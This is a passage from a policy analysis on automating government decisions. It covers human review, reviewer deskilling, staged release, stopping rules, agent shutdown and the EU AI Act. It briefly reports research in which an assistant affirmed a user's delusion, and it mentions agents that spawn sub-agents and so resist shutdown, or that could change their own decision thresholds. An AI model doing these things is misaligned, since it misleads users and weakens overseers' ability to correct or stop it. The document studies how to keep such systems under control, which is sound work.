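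Training may make people less likely to follow incorrect advice without making them less likely to reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 1,592 members of the public. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice, and the cadets' background didn't seem to make them more willing to follow correct advice. Results for cadets may not apply to benefits clerks, but rejecting correct advice is the mistake that pushed the total in the table above 100.

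The best evidence for human review comes from real decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. Because of a technical fault, the system sometimes showed them the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with other information, including what the caller had said. Green acknowledges that staff in this study overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

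### Language models as advisers

There is still little evidence on how officials review the work of language models, and the older studies may not apply. A risk score is a number, whereas a language model can write a persuasive case for denying a claim. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that fluent explanations make advice seem more credible, and that a model writes in the same voice on every subject, including those where the user can't check it. If an AI agent acts on the advice, an early misjudgment can also influence how it plans and evaluates its later steps.

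There are much larger studies of ordinary users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. They call people situationally disempowered to the extent that they hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or act against their own values. Since they could rarely tell someone's values from a transcript, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, they rated a conversation as having severe potential to distort a user's view of reality if the assistant confirmed the user's delusion about a government plot.

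The most common severe type was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software development. Signs that a user's beliefs had actually become distorted appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues regard this as a lower bound because people who regret following an assistant's advice may never return to say so. A Claude model rated the conversations, and its ratings were usually close to those of human raters. Two of the four authors worked for Anthropic.

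These percentages can't serve as estimates for public administration, because someone asking for advice about a partner chooses to have the conversation, while a clerk works with files, rules and a supervisor. Two other findings are more useful to an agency. The risk was concentrated in matters that involve values, so a clerk may be safer asking an assistant to add up rent payments than asking whether a claimant had a good excuse for applying late. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, so an agency can't assume an assistant is good for its clerks' judgment just because they like it.

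Sharma and colleagues also distinguish losing control from losing ability. In one of their examples, someone who wants to protect a forest but is short of time asks an AI to write a public comment about a development there. The comment fails to express the person's position, although the person could have written a better one. Similarly, reviewers with 58 seconds may know how to assess a rent claim and still sign refusals that they would have rejected with more time.

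### Whether reviewers keep their skills

People can also lose a skill without losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. A reviewer is different because they need the skill that the system makes less necessary in order to catch its mistakes.

The most direct evidence on this kind of loss comes from doctors. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and switched it on only on certain days. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its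 introduction and the three months after.

Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

But the study wasn't a randomised comparison of the two periods. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal variation, a general trend or a different mix of patients could also explain the fall. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

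A later trial in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 13 doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. It covered 5,013 examinations, done before the doctors used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
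|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the results were adjusted for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. The trial can't rule out a small decline among the experienced doctors, and some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. Another commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also interprets data on AI-assisted colonoscopy as reassuring.

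It may matter that the Polish doctors kept switching between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegian doctors had no AI at all in the last phase. Perhaps people pay less attention when they are used to frequent help, and recover when they know it has gone. Neither study tested this. Together, the studies make a rapid, inevitable loss of skill look unlikely, at least among doctors who still do the whole examination themselves.

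Benefits reviewers might fare worse than doctors, because they may stop assessing claims altogether and only read what the system has written. A doctor can also send a growth to a laboratory and learn whether it was an adenoma, whereas a clerk who wrongly approves a refusal may never hear about it. But much of what a clerk needs to know is written in statutes and manuals, which a new employee can study. Nobody appears to have measured how fast benefits staff lose their skills after automation, so the figure of 17% a year in Sahoo's equation is a guess.

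### Tracking and tracing

Even a skilled reviewer who signs every decision may not control any of them. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons.

Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. If a fact gives those people a good reason to decide differently, the decision should change. Their tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person who designs or operates the system, understands what it can do, and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

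The rent office with 58-second reviews fails the tracking condition for the woman's claim. Parliament wanted to help people without an income, so her lack of wages should change the outcome. The software doesn't have that information and the reviewer has no time to find it, so she would sign the same refusal whether or not the restaurant had paid the woman.

The reviewer doesn't satisfy the tracing condition either if she has never learned how often the system is wrong or what it leaves out. The manager who gave her 58 seconds might satisfy it, if he understands what the system misses and accepts responsibility for the refusals that follow. There is then no responsibility gap, but the reviewer may still get the blame. Green describes this happening in Detroit, where the police chief blamed the wrongful arrest on sloppy investigators, even though he had admitted that the department's facial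 recognition was wrong 96% of the time.

An electricity relay, by contrast, can meet both conditions without human review. It responds to the grid's frequency, which is what its engineers care about, and they understand what it will do and answer for it. Having a person approve each decision is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for control in this sense.

The two conditions are better for finding what is missing than for deciding whether an office has enough control. Every system ignores some relevant facts, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set no limit on how many it may ignore. Green notes that even in the debate about weapons, supporters of meaningful human control disagree on what it requires.

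### Conditions under which review can work

Defenders of human review can accept most of this criticism but answer that it applies to badly organised review, and that the hotline workers in Allegheny County show what people can do in better conditions. The evidence supports four conditions, some better than others.

Reviewers need enough time. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks may increase reliance on a machine. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot on their minds. No study gives a minimum review time for a rent claim, but an office could find one by timing experienced clerks.

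Reviewers also need information from outside the system, as the hotline workers had. The office can build on this by having reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the recommendation, which Green considers promising. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the remedies for overreliance into those that make people weigh the evidence themselves, as a preliminary decision does, and those that help them understand the system, such as by explaining its output or showing how certain it is. Given the poor results for explanations, an office should probably start with the first kind.

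Reviewers need the authority to refuse a decision, since they can't correct one they have no power to change. But the American judges had full authority and often used it badly, so authority helps only when reviewers also have time and information.

The case for not penalising refusals is partly an inference. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people examine decisions more thoroughly and consider more information when they feel accountable for them. Accountability could have the opposite effect if an office holds reviewers accountable only for disagreeing with the system. If overruling it requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval, while agreeing takes one click, a busy reviewer has reason to agree. A ministry that wants savings, as the Australian government did with Robodebt, might also look unfavourably on staff who keep approving claims. An office could reduce the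 pressure to agree by also asking for written reasons for a random sample of agreements.

Rewarding disagreement would be a mistake too. Under some of the guidance Green studied, decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But if a system is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer who saw all its decisions would agree with 99% of them, and someone who approved everything without reading would agree with 100%. It is almost impossible to tell the two apart by their agreement rates. Pressure to disagree more would lead careful reviewers to overturn correct decisions. Green argues that an agency that trusts an algorithm only because people will frequently override it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

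An office can tell the two reviewers apart by mixing files with known mistakes into their ordinary work. The person who approves everything will catch none of the mistakes. Some of the test files should have records that look complete but are false, like the woman's. The office should also include some correct decisions, to see how often reviewers overturn them.

Meeting the four conditions for every decision would cost most of what automation saves, so offices have to choose which decisions to review. Suppose one decision in ten is a refusal or a cut, which makes 1,000 a day. If the office reviewed only these, its 20 reviewers would have almost ten minutes for each, and 50 reviewers would have 24. A person would see every wrongful refusal and cut, including those the system classed as routine. Wrongful approvals would still get through, and some would later leave claimants in debt, but the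 office would have paid the rent while it looked for the mistake.

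## Conditions for using a single system more safely

An agency can't guarantee that an automated system will make no mistakes, but it can limit how many people a mistake affects and how much of the harm is permanent. Suppose an agency wants to automate the recovery of overpaid benefits, the task that went wrong in Robodebt. It has 60 clerks, who each decide 20 cases a day. All figures for this agency are illustrative, and a real agency would have to measure its own.

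### Which decisions to automate

Official guidance increasingly sorts decisions by what happens when they are wrong. Under Singapore's framework for AI agents, as summarised by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), organisations should consider how much error a field can tolerate and whether they could reverse an agent's actions. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes classifying each use by the type of risk, the sensitivity of the sector and whether errors can be reversed. Canada has a firmer rule, described in *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), that a person must make the final decision in any federal system at the two highest impact levels.

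Reversibility deserves the most weight. If the agency wrongly writes to tell someone that she owes £300, it can withdraw the letter. But if it takes the £300 from her benefit in the week her rent is due, she may lose her flat, and a refund won't get it back.

| Decision | Harm if it is wrong | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that two records disagree | None yet | Automated |
| Cancel a debt | The agency loses some money | Automated, with random checks |
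| Demand up to £500, with proof of income for the right weeks | A worrying letter and a payment the agency can refund | Automated, with appeal |
| Demand more than £500, or decide when records conflict | Debts or arrears that a refund may not repair | Decision support |
| Deduct money from a current benefit, or accuse someone of fraud | Eviction or a criminal record | Human only |

In the last row, a clerk gathers the evidence and decides without a score or recommendation. Decision support is suitable only if clerks have the time, outside information and authority they need to review its output effectively.

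The table classifies harm to one person, but a small harm becomes serious when one rule imposes it on 100,000 people. Only people at the agency should therefore change the rule itself. The agent should not be able to raise its own threshold from £500 to £600, for example, because that decision would apply to everyone the rule covers.

Suppose 1,000 of the 1,200 daily cases are small and clear enough for the system to decide. The other 200 still need ten clerks.

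### Before anyone receives a letter

An agency should establish that a rule is lawful before trying to make it accurate. Lawyers can find a legal fault early and cheaply, as they did with Robodebt, but officials can suppress their advice. The agency should therefore publish the advice along with the rule, so that outsiders can tell whether the system does what the lawyers approved.

Clerks then try the rule on old files with a payslip for every week. They should include seasonal workers, people with two jobs and people whose employers collapsed. Income averaging would have failed this test on any student who worked for half the year. The test might take a few clerks a few weeks.

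Old files can't show how the system handles new data, so the agency next runs a trial in which clerks and the system decide the same new cases, but only the clerks' decisions take effect. When a clerk and the system disagree, a third person finds out what the claimant earned. The two may also agree on a wrong answer because both relied on the same false payroll report, so checkers also gather outside evidence on 300 random cases.

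If the agency finds no mistakes in *n* random cases, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. For 300 cases, that is 1%. At two hours a case, checking them takes 600 hours, or about four months of one person's time. Unlike a court deciding on bail, the agency can find out the right answer in most of the cases it checks.

The Australian Government has a similar requirement for AI agents. Its agencies must confirm that their data are good enough for the level of autonomy they plan before they go beyond early design or experiments. An outsider can check this only if the agency publishes its assessment.

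### Limited release and a stopping rule

The system now starts sending real demands, but only 100 a day for 20 working days. No payment is due for 60 days. Each day, checkers pick 20 of the 100 decisions at random and spend up to five working days looking for evidence outside the system. The system stops when they find a fifth wrong decision. It also stops after the 20 days whatever they find, and restarts only if a named official reads the results and signs an approval for another stage.

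Checkers won't recognise every mistake. If they recognise 80% of the wrong decisions they examine, the results would look like this:

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Chance of finding five errors | People wronged in the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 10 |
| 1% | 22% | About 20 |
| 2% | 77% | About 40 |
| 5% | Over 99% | About 60 |
| 20% | Over 99% | About 140 |
| 100% | Over 99% | 600 |

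The last row gives the largest number of people the system could wrong before stopping. If every decision is wrong, the first day's sample contains far more than five errors. But the checkers don't finish that sample until the sixth day, and by then the system has sent 6 × 100 = 600 false demands. Robodebt sent 20,000 notices a week, or 24,000 in six working days.

The agency can do much better by holding each day's letters until the checkers have finished with that day's sample. People are then at risk only from errors that the checkers miss or don't sample. The average number wronged before the fifth discovery is at most about:

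errors allowed / (share checked × share recognised) = 5 / (0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 31

It could be higher by chance, but it would exceed 55 only about one time in 20. The delay sets the agency back a week on debts that may be years old. An office that pays urgent benefits couldn't delay its decisions like this.

The formula no longer includes the daily limit, so the agency could expand to 1,000 decisions a day without raising the average number of people wronged before a stop, provided it still checked a fifth of the decisions. That would take 200 checks a day and 50 checkers, as many people as the system replaces. If the agency stays at 20 checks a day, it needs only five checkers, but the average number wronged rises to about 310. Before it expands, the agency has to choose openly between using more checkers and wronging more people.

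All these figures assume that the checkers can recognise the fault. If they share the system's error about the law, they could approve every wrong decision, up to all 2,000 decisions in the first stage or all 20,000 at full scale.

Evidence that staged release works comes mainly from engineering. CrowdStrike adopted it after its faulty update. The five-second pause during the flash crash is an example of an automatic stop, but no benefits agency appears to have published a test of a stopping rule. Xavier proposes similar "if-then" triggers, which would suspend a system or bring in independent review when a stated warning sign appears, but acknowledges that he has not tested his framework. The most important part of his proposal is that the triggers act automatically, because with Robodebt every warning depended on someone choosing to act on it.

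### Notice, reasons and appeal

Letters about decisions should state the facts behind them, because claimants know their own cases and can spot errors that checkers, who see only a sample, may miss. Suppose the woman who never received her last wages from the restaurant did get help with her rent, and the agency later decides that she was overpaid. If its letter says only "you owe £300", she has little to dispute. If it says that she earned £1,500 in March according to her employer's payroll report, she can see the mistake at once. The letter should also give the telephone number of someone who can correct the mistake.

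Sending clear letters costs little, but some mistakes still go unchallenged, as Michigan's unappealed fraud findings showed. The agency must therefore be able to prove the debt without a reply from the recipient, and it should never count silence as evidence.

If she objects, collection stops until a person has reviewed her case. The reviewer needs the power to cancel the debt and should not be the person who approved the demand. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people who receive letters each day object, and each objection takes 48 minutes, twice as long as an ordinary case. The agency then needs ten people to handle them. Reviewing objections is likely to be the most expensive safeguard.

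Appeals can correct individual mistakes without preventing new ones. Australian tribunals cancelled debts for years while the department kept issuing more in the same way. Each successful appeal should therefore count towards the five errors that stop the system. The agency should search for everyone affected by the same fault and correct their cases without waiting for them to appeal.

### Audit by people the agency can't mislead

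An agency that wants to save money may ignore what its own checkers find. An outside auditor can reduce this danger, but only by looking beyond the information officials provide, since officials may mislead the auditor, as happened to the Australian ombudsman.

The auditor should choose cases directly from the agency's database, contact the people concerned and publish the error rate. Michigan reviewed its unappealed findings only after the harm was done. An auditor who took 300 random cases a year could carry out a similar review while the system was running.

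Records make such an audit possible. Under Australia's technical standard for AI in government, agencies must be able to trace and audit a system from end to end, according to the law firm Mallesons. New South Wales goes further by requiring agencies to register every use of AI, refer the riskiest to a review committee and reassess a system whenever its function changes. Blycha and colleagues note that the first annual attestations under these rules are due in October 2027, so it is too early to know whether they detect any problems. A system can also apply an unlawful rule every time and still produce an accurate log. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* recommends audits, experiments and impact assessments in proportion to the risk. For this agency, five full-time posts could cover the legal work, the engineering and a contribution towards the auditor's costs.

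### Switching the system off

The agency should decide in advance what switching the system off involves. It must stop new decisions and freeze collection, because the payment system could otherwise go on collecting money under old decisions. It must also withdraw unsent letters and notify people who have already received one.

An AI agent is harder to stop than a fixed program because it may have started other agents. The Australian Government tells agencies to plan for the secure shutdown of individual agents as well as the computers they run on. Blycha and colleagues recommend rehearsing the withdrawal of each type of agent's authority and measuring how long the agent keeps acting afterwards. These tests need few resources, and an outsider can check the result by comparing the time of the withdrawal order with the time of the agent's last action.

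The agency also needs fallback capacity, meaning the staff, skills and records to carry on without the system. If 10% of the staff who can do the work by hand leave each year and nobody replaces them, the share left after ten years is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

So about 35% remain. No single year looks alarming, which makes the loss easy to ignore.

To set a minimum, the agency first asks what can't wait. New debts can. People's objections can't, and the 100 that arrive each day take as much time as 200 ordinary cases. Clerks used to decide 20 cases a day, but in a drill without the system they manage only 80% of that. Training a replacement takes a year, during which another 10% may leave. The minimum is therefore:

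urgent cases / (normal pace × drill speed × share who stay) = 200 / (20 × 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 13.9

The agency needs at least 14 trained people. After automation it will have 20, ten who decide cases and ten who handle objections. If it stops hiring, it will fall below 14 during the fourth year, but replacing one or two people a year is enough to keep it at 14.

A fault that stops the system will also bring in more objections, so the agency should use the figures from a bad week. It should repeat the drill every three months. If something breaks unnoticed between drills, such as an expired login, the agency will discover it after six weeks on average, compared with six months if drills were annual. Four one-day drills for 14 people take 56 working days a year, about a quarter of one post. If the clerks' speed in a drill falls to 60%, the minimum under the formula rises to 19.

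The same calculation is much less favourable for a benefits office. If 1,000 claims a day can't wait, the office needs 70 people in reserve, more than the 50 who did the work before automation. It could avoid this by paying everyone last month's amount during a breakdown and having clerks handle only new claims and urgent changes. Some of these payments would be wrong, but repaying £50 later is easier for a family than going without money for food.

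### A named person for every agent

Official guidance generally calls for a person to be accountable for what an agent does. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) stressed human accountability when it announced its framework in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Under the Australian Government's guidance of June 2026, agencies must make a person accountable for an agent's decisions, even when the agent makes them on its own over many steps. Agencies should also enable people to intervene in high-risk or irreversible actions. The government describes this as best practice that it expects agencies to follow.

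The Australian guidance is weaker on explanations because it suggests recording a language model's written reasoning, which isn't a reliable explanation. The OECD working group was set up to find out what governing with agents should look like in practice. Its members come from countries with different laws and don't expect agents to develop the same way in each country.

Blycha and colleagues propose a much more detailed scheme called Autonomy Under Law. An agency would enter each AI agent in an independent public register and link it to an identified person or organisation. For a government decision, the agent's instructions would name the officer with the legal power to make it and set out what the agent may do. Separate software would check each action beforehand and allow it, block it, send it elsewhere for a decision or refer it to the officer. If the officer approved, only that exact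 action could go ahead, and the record would show who had approved it.

In the example, the agent could demand £300 when payslips prove the debt. The software would block any attempt to deduct money from a current benefit. If a claimant's statement contradicted the payroll report, the case would go to the officer. If the agency withdrew the agent's authority, every sub-agent it had created would lose authority too.

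One officer can't read 1,000 decisions a day, but she can decide beforehand what the system may do, much as an investor can set the price at which a computer should sell shares. Blycha and colleagues call this "judgment written in advance". The proposal also addresses a legal difficulty. In 2018 most of the judges in an Australian case held that a computer-generated letter did not record a decision, because no authorised officer had gone through the mental process of reaching one. An agency that automates carelessly might send thousands of demands with no legal decision behind them.

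Critics can object that holding one named officer responsible is too simple for the way agents work. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) points out that an agent acts over a long series of steps, which moves discretion away from identifiable people. The named officer may understand few of those steps and still get the blame.

Robodebt also shows that naming a responsible officer is not enough. The inquiry could identify many of the ministers and officials involved, but the main problem was that nobody had made them stop. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) describes accountability as a relationship between someone who gives an account and someone who requests or judges it, which can lead to remedies and compensation as well as punishment. The agency should therefore give its named officer the checkers' results directly and the power to stop the system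 without asking a minister. Her pay shouldn't depend on how much money the agency recovers. She should answer to the outside auditor, and a tribunal should be able to order the agency to repair the harm.

Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't ensure that an officer thinks before approving something, and that badly written instructions could do more harm than good. They propose reducing what an agent may do if it refers too many cases to the officer, which would help prevent hurried reviews. They are running simulations to compare agents under their system with agents under ordinary controls, but had published no results by November 2026.

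The agency can already name an officer, publish the limits on its system and record who approved each exception, using ordinary software. A public register becomes more useful when agents from many organisations deal with one another and an agency can't tell whom an outside agent represents.

### Whether safeguards erase the savings

The safeguards cost £900,000 a year. Of its original 60 posts, the agency keeps 30: ten clerks for the cases that people decide, ten for objections, five checkers, and five posts for legal, technical and audit work. Without safeguards, it would have kept ten. At £45,000 a post, the 20 extra posts reduce the annual savings from £2.25 million to £1.35 million, before the cost of the software.

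Public bodies rarely publish what such safeguards cost, but the cost of failure is easier to find. Australia's second Robodebt settlement alone was A$475 million, or about A$1,250 for each of the 381,000 people who received refunds. At an assumed A$80 an hour, that would have paid for more than 15 hours of work on each person's case. Michigan paid $20 million to settle a class action over MiDAS, according to Blycha and colleagues. That is about $450 for each of the roughly 44,000 findings the state reversed, enough for nine hours of checking per finding at $50 an hour.

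These comparisons use programmes that failed. An agency with a sound system would pay for safeguards without avoiding any such bill, so agencies have to consider how likely a failure is. Safeguards that cost the illustrative agency £900,000 a year are worth the money if they prevent at least one £20 million failure every 22 years. Nobody knows how often such failures happen, but four governments made serious mistakes of this kind within a few years. The calculation leaves out the harm to claimants that money can't repair.

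*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) considers a broader objection, that extra procedures will make government even slower and prevent it from using AI well. It replies in part that developers can train AI systems to pursue public goals directly, which may reduce the need for procedural checks. This could help where a model would otherwise misunderstand its task. But the paper accepts that a system can also pursue the wrong goal. A perfectly obedient system would have averaged incomes as Robodebt's officials wanted.

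For some programmes, the safeguards will cost more than automation saves. If most cases are disputed or hard to reverse, the agency should keep its clerks and perhaps use software to collect documents. It shouldn't make automation cheaper by leaving claimants to do the checking. Robodebt looked cheaper partly because the department didn't count the hours people spent proving their income.

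## Limits on what a society hands over to machines

Fifty agencies could each adopt every safeguard in the debt-recovery example and still create a problem together. If each cut the number of clerks deciding cases from 60 to ten, the national total would fall from 3,000 to 500. Every agency might plan to borrow staff from its neighbours if its system failed, but the neighbours would have made the same plan and have nobody to lend. Colleges would stop teaching benefits law because so few agencies were hiring. A minister who wanted to push through an unlawful order would also need 2,500 fewer clerks to cooperate.

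Each decision in this example is reasonable. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the same pattern generally as a series of sensible delegations that together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change objectives. No agency controls how much is delegated overall, so a parliament or government has to. Some of the measures available to it would make it much easier than others for a later government to reverse course.

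### Decisions that only people may make

A society can forbid machines to make certain decisions, however well they perform. Proposals usually cover making law, judging people, using force, and changing the rules about what machines may decide. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that regulators require human oversight of critical decisions, limit AI's autonomy in particular fields, and restrict AI systems' ownership of assets and participation in markets.

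Several countries already reserve some decisions for people. Germany's general law on administrative procedure allows a fully automated decision only if a statute permits it and the decision involves no discretion. A looser provision for social benefits allows full automation unless something about the case calls for an official. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council ruled that an agency can't base a decision about someone solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the control and approval of the people in charge. That ruling would rule out the most autonomous version of the rent-support agent, which tightens its own fraud threshold.

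Competition between states could put those that keep such limits at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues point out that limiting AI usually means giving up some of its benefits, and that the temptation to evade a limit grows with the benefits given up. A country that insisted on human approval for every shot by its air defences might lose to one that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect most limits of this kind to be stopgaps.

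But the burden of reserving a decision for people depends largely on how often they have to make it. A benefits office may make 10,000 decisions a day, while a parliament might change the rules for automating benefits once a year. Keeping that yearly decision with people would add almost no work, and a later government would need that power to take back the decisions handed to machines. Even military rivals have agreed on a limit. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, although they set up no way to verify that either country does so.

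A decision reserved for people can also become a formality. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a law about water meters, and a councillor revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. The councillors still held the vote, but they cast it without knowing this. If members of a parliament couldn't judge a bill without AI, reserving lawmaking for them would protect very little.

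Putting an expiry date on permission to automate would help a parliament keep control. Britain's Parliament has used expiry dates to control the army since 1689, and it still has to pass a new Armed Forces Act every five years to keep military law in force. Automation would likewise end unless members voted to continue it. However, they might renew the permission without much thought, and they would have no real choice if the agency using the system no longer had staff who could take over the work.

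### What the AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act bans a few practices outright, including social scoring, but it allows most uses in government on certain conditions. Suppliers of "high-risk" systems must manage risks throughout a system's life, use suitable data, document how the system works, and build it to keep logs and permit human oversight. An agency that uses one must appoint competent overseers and monitor how it performs. Other duties depend on the field:

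| High-risk system | Rules apply from | Public body must assess effects on rights | Affected person can demand an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding who gets essential public benefits | 2 December 2027 | Yes | Yes |
| Helping judges to research or apply the law | 2 December 2027 | Yes | Yes |
| Safety components of power, gas, water, heating, road traffic and critical digital systems | 2 December 2027 | No | No |
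| Safety components of products such as lifts | 2 August 2028 | No | No |

The rules for benefits, courts and infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The law that postponed them entered into force only days before that date, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). That law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards and late national arrangements for governing AI and checking that systems comply.

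The standards matter because suppliers who follow them will be legally presumed to comply with the Act, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). But the new dates don't depend on when the standards appear. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published on 20 November, advises companies not to count on another extension. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendments only delayed them. People who depend on those systems have the opposite complaint, since they must wait 16 more months for protection.

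Some high-risk systems may have longer to comply. Legal 500 explains that a system already in use on the relevant date generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The rule is stricter for systems used by public authorities, and the Act as passed in 2024 required even those already in use to comply by 2 August 2030. An agency therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027, although it would be safer to wait until its supplier can meet the requirements.

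The amendments also redefined "safety component", which particularly affects infrastructure. The official text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, excludes systems used solely for non-safety purposes such as efficiency or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Software that schedules electricity use for when power is cheap might fall outside the high-risk class if its supplier expects a failure only to raise bills. But the danger from a failure can depend on what else relies on the system, which the supplier may not know.

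This is part of a wider gap in the Act, which mostly regulates one system at a time. All fifty agencies could comply while the country lost nearly all its experienced clerks. The Act requires a means of stopping a high-risk system but doesn't require the agency to keep staff who could do the work without the system.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, sorts systems into four impact levels, partly by how reversible their effects are. At the two highest levels, where the effects are difficult or impossible to reverse, federal agencies need both a contingency plan and a human decision-maker. Because the directive is government policy and not a statute, a government could weaken it without a vote in parliament.

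Britain, by contrast, relaxed its general restriction on solely automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, except where they use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions, let them comment on and contest those decisions, and provide human intervention. Those rights could help the woman in the rent case, but they don't limit how much of the government a minister can automate.

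### Separate suppliers and separate records

Governments can also make automation easier to reverse through the way they buy and connect systems. Suppose ten agencies use one model that fails on 1% of days. If five switch to a second model that fails as often but independently, all ten agencies will fail together on only 0.01% of days, but at least five will fail on about 2% of days. Having more frequent but mostly smaller breakdowns is usually better, though the benefit shrinks if the two models share errors.

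A second supplier is expensive because an agency has to test and audit both products. If the debt-recovery agency had to duplicate its five legal, technical and audit posts, it would pay another £225,000 a year. A cheaper precaution is to make sure it can leave its only supplier. To do that, it would need its own copies of the records, decision rules and test cases, in a form that another company's software can read. EU law already requires cloud companies to help customers switch, and from January 2027 it forbids them to charge for it. Xavier proposes that public bodies review their dependence on suppliers every three or six months, which would show whether a ministry was losing the ability to leave.

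Limits on linking records have a longer history. Since 1988 American law has generally forbidden federal agencies to cut someone's benefits solely because two computer records disagree. The agencies must first verify the information independently, notify the person and allow time for a reply. Such a rule would have stopped most of Robodebt. In 2020 a Dutch court went further and halted SyRI, a system that combined data from many agencies to predict welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life and outsiders couldn't check how it worked.

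These limits also burden claimants. If the benefits office can't see tax records, the woman in the rent case has to prove her income herself, and people who struggle with forms may get nothing. A government could reduce this burden by treating decisions that help people differently from decisions that harm them. Linked records could start a payment automatically, but a person would have to confirm the facts before anyone stopped one. This would also slow the spread of a false record, since the housing office and the bank couldn't act against her just because the benefits office had. The same rule could apply to AI agents that exchange information about people.

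Public ownership would protect a government from a supplier that raises its prices, goes bankrupt or withdraws its product. Brazil's central bank has run the country's instant-payment system, Pix, since 2020, and in 2025 Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open language model that anyone can inspect and run. But the state has to pay for development and compete with private companies for engineers. Ownership also doesn't make a system easier to correct, as Robodebt belonged to the department that refused to stop it. Nor does it prevent data loss, since the South Korean files that burned were in a government data centre. Public ownership could even increase the danger from a ruler who wants obedient machines, by removing a company that might refuse the ruler's demands.

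### Taxing AI and paying for people

Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments will neglect people they no longer need. They propose progressive taxes on revenue from AI to redistribute money and subsidise human participation in important sectors. Irwin and colleagues develop a version called a token tax. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and companies usually charge by the token. The tax would be a percentage of that charge, so at a 10% rate an AI company would owe 10 cents for every $1 of tokens it sold.

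The tax would go to the country where people use the AI, even if the model runs abroad, which would make it harder to avoid by moving profits. Companies that rent out computing power would check the number of tokens. If they couldn't verify it from outside the model, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort they would inspect the model's workings. Irwin and colleagues also compare the token tax with other "robot taxes". In their own judgment, it is easy to audit and less harmful to innovation than higher corporation taxes or a tax on raw computation. How to tax people who run a model on their own machines remains an open problem.

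A token tax could raise money, but probably not enough to replace taxes on work. For a 10% tax to raise 10% of GDP, spending on taxable AI would have to equal the entire GDP. Even at a 50% rate, it would have to equal a fifth of GDP.

Irwin and colleagues would also tax only final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment. A bank that bought an AI service to replace its loan officers would therefore pay nothing, although one purpose of a robot tax is to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers. If the tax covered government purchases, a ministry that replaced its clerks with AI would in effect pay the tax to itself.

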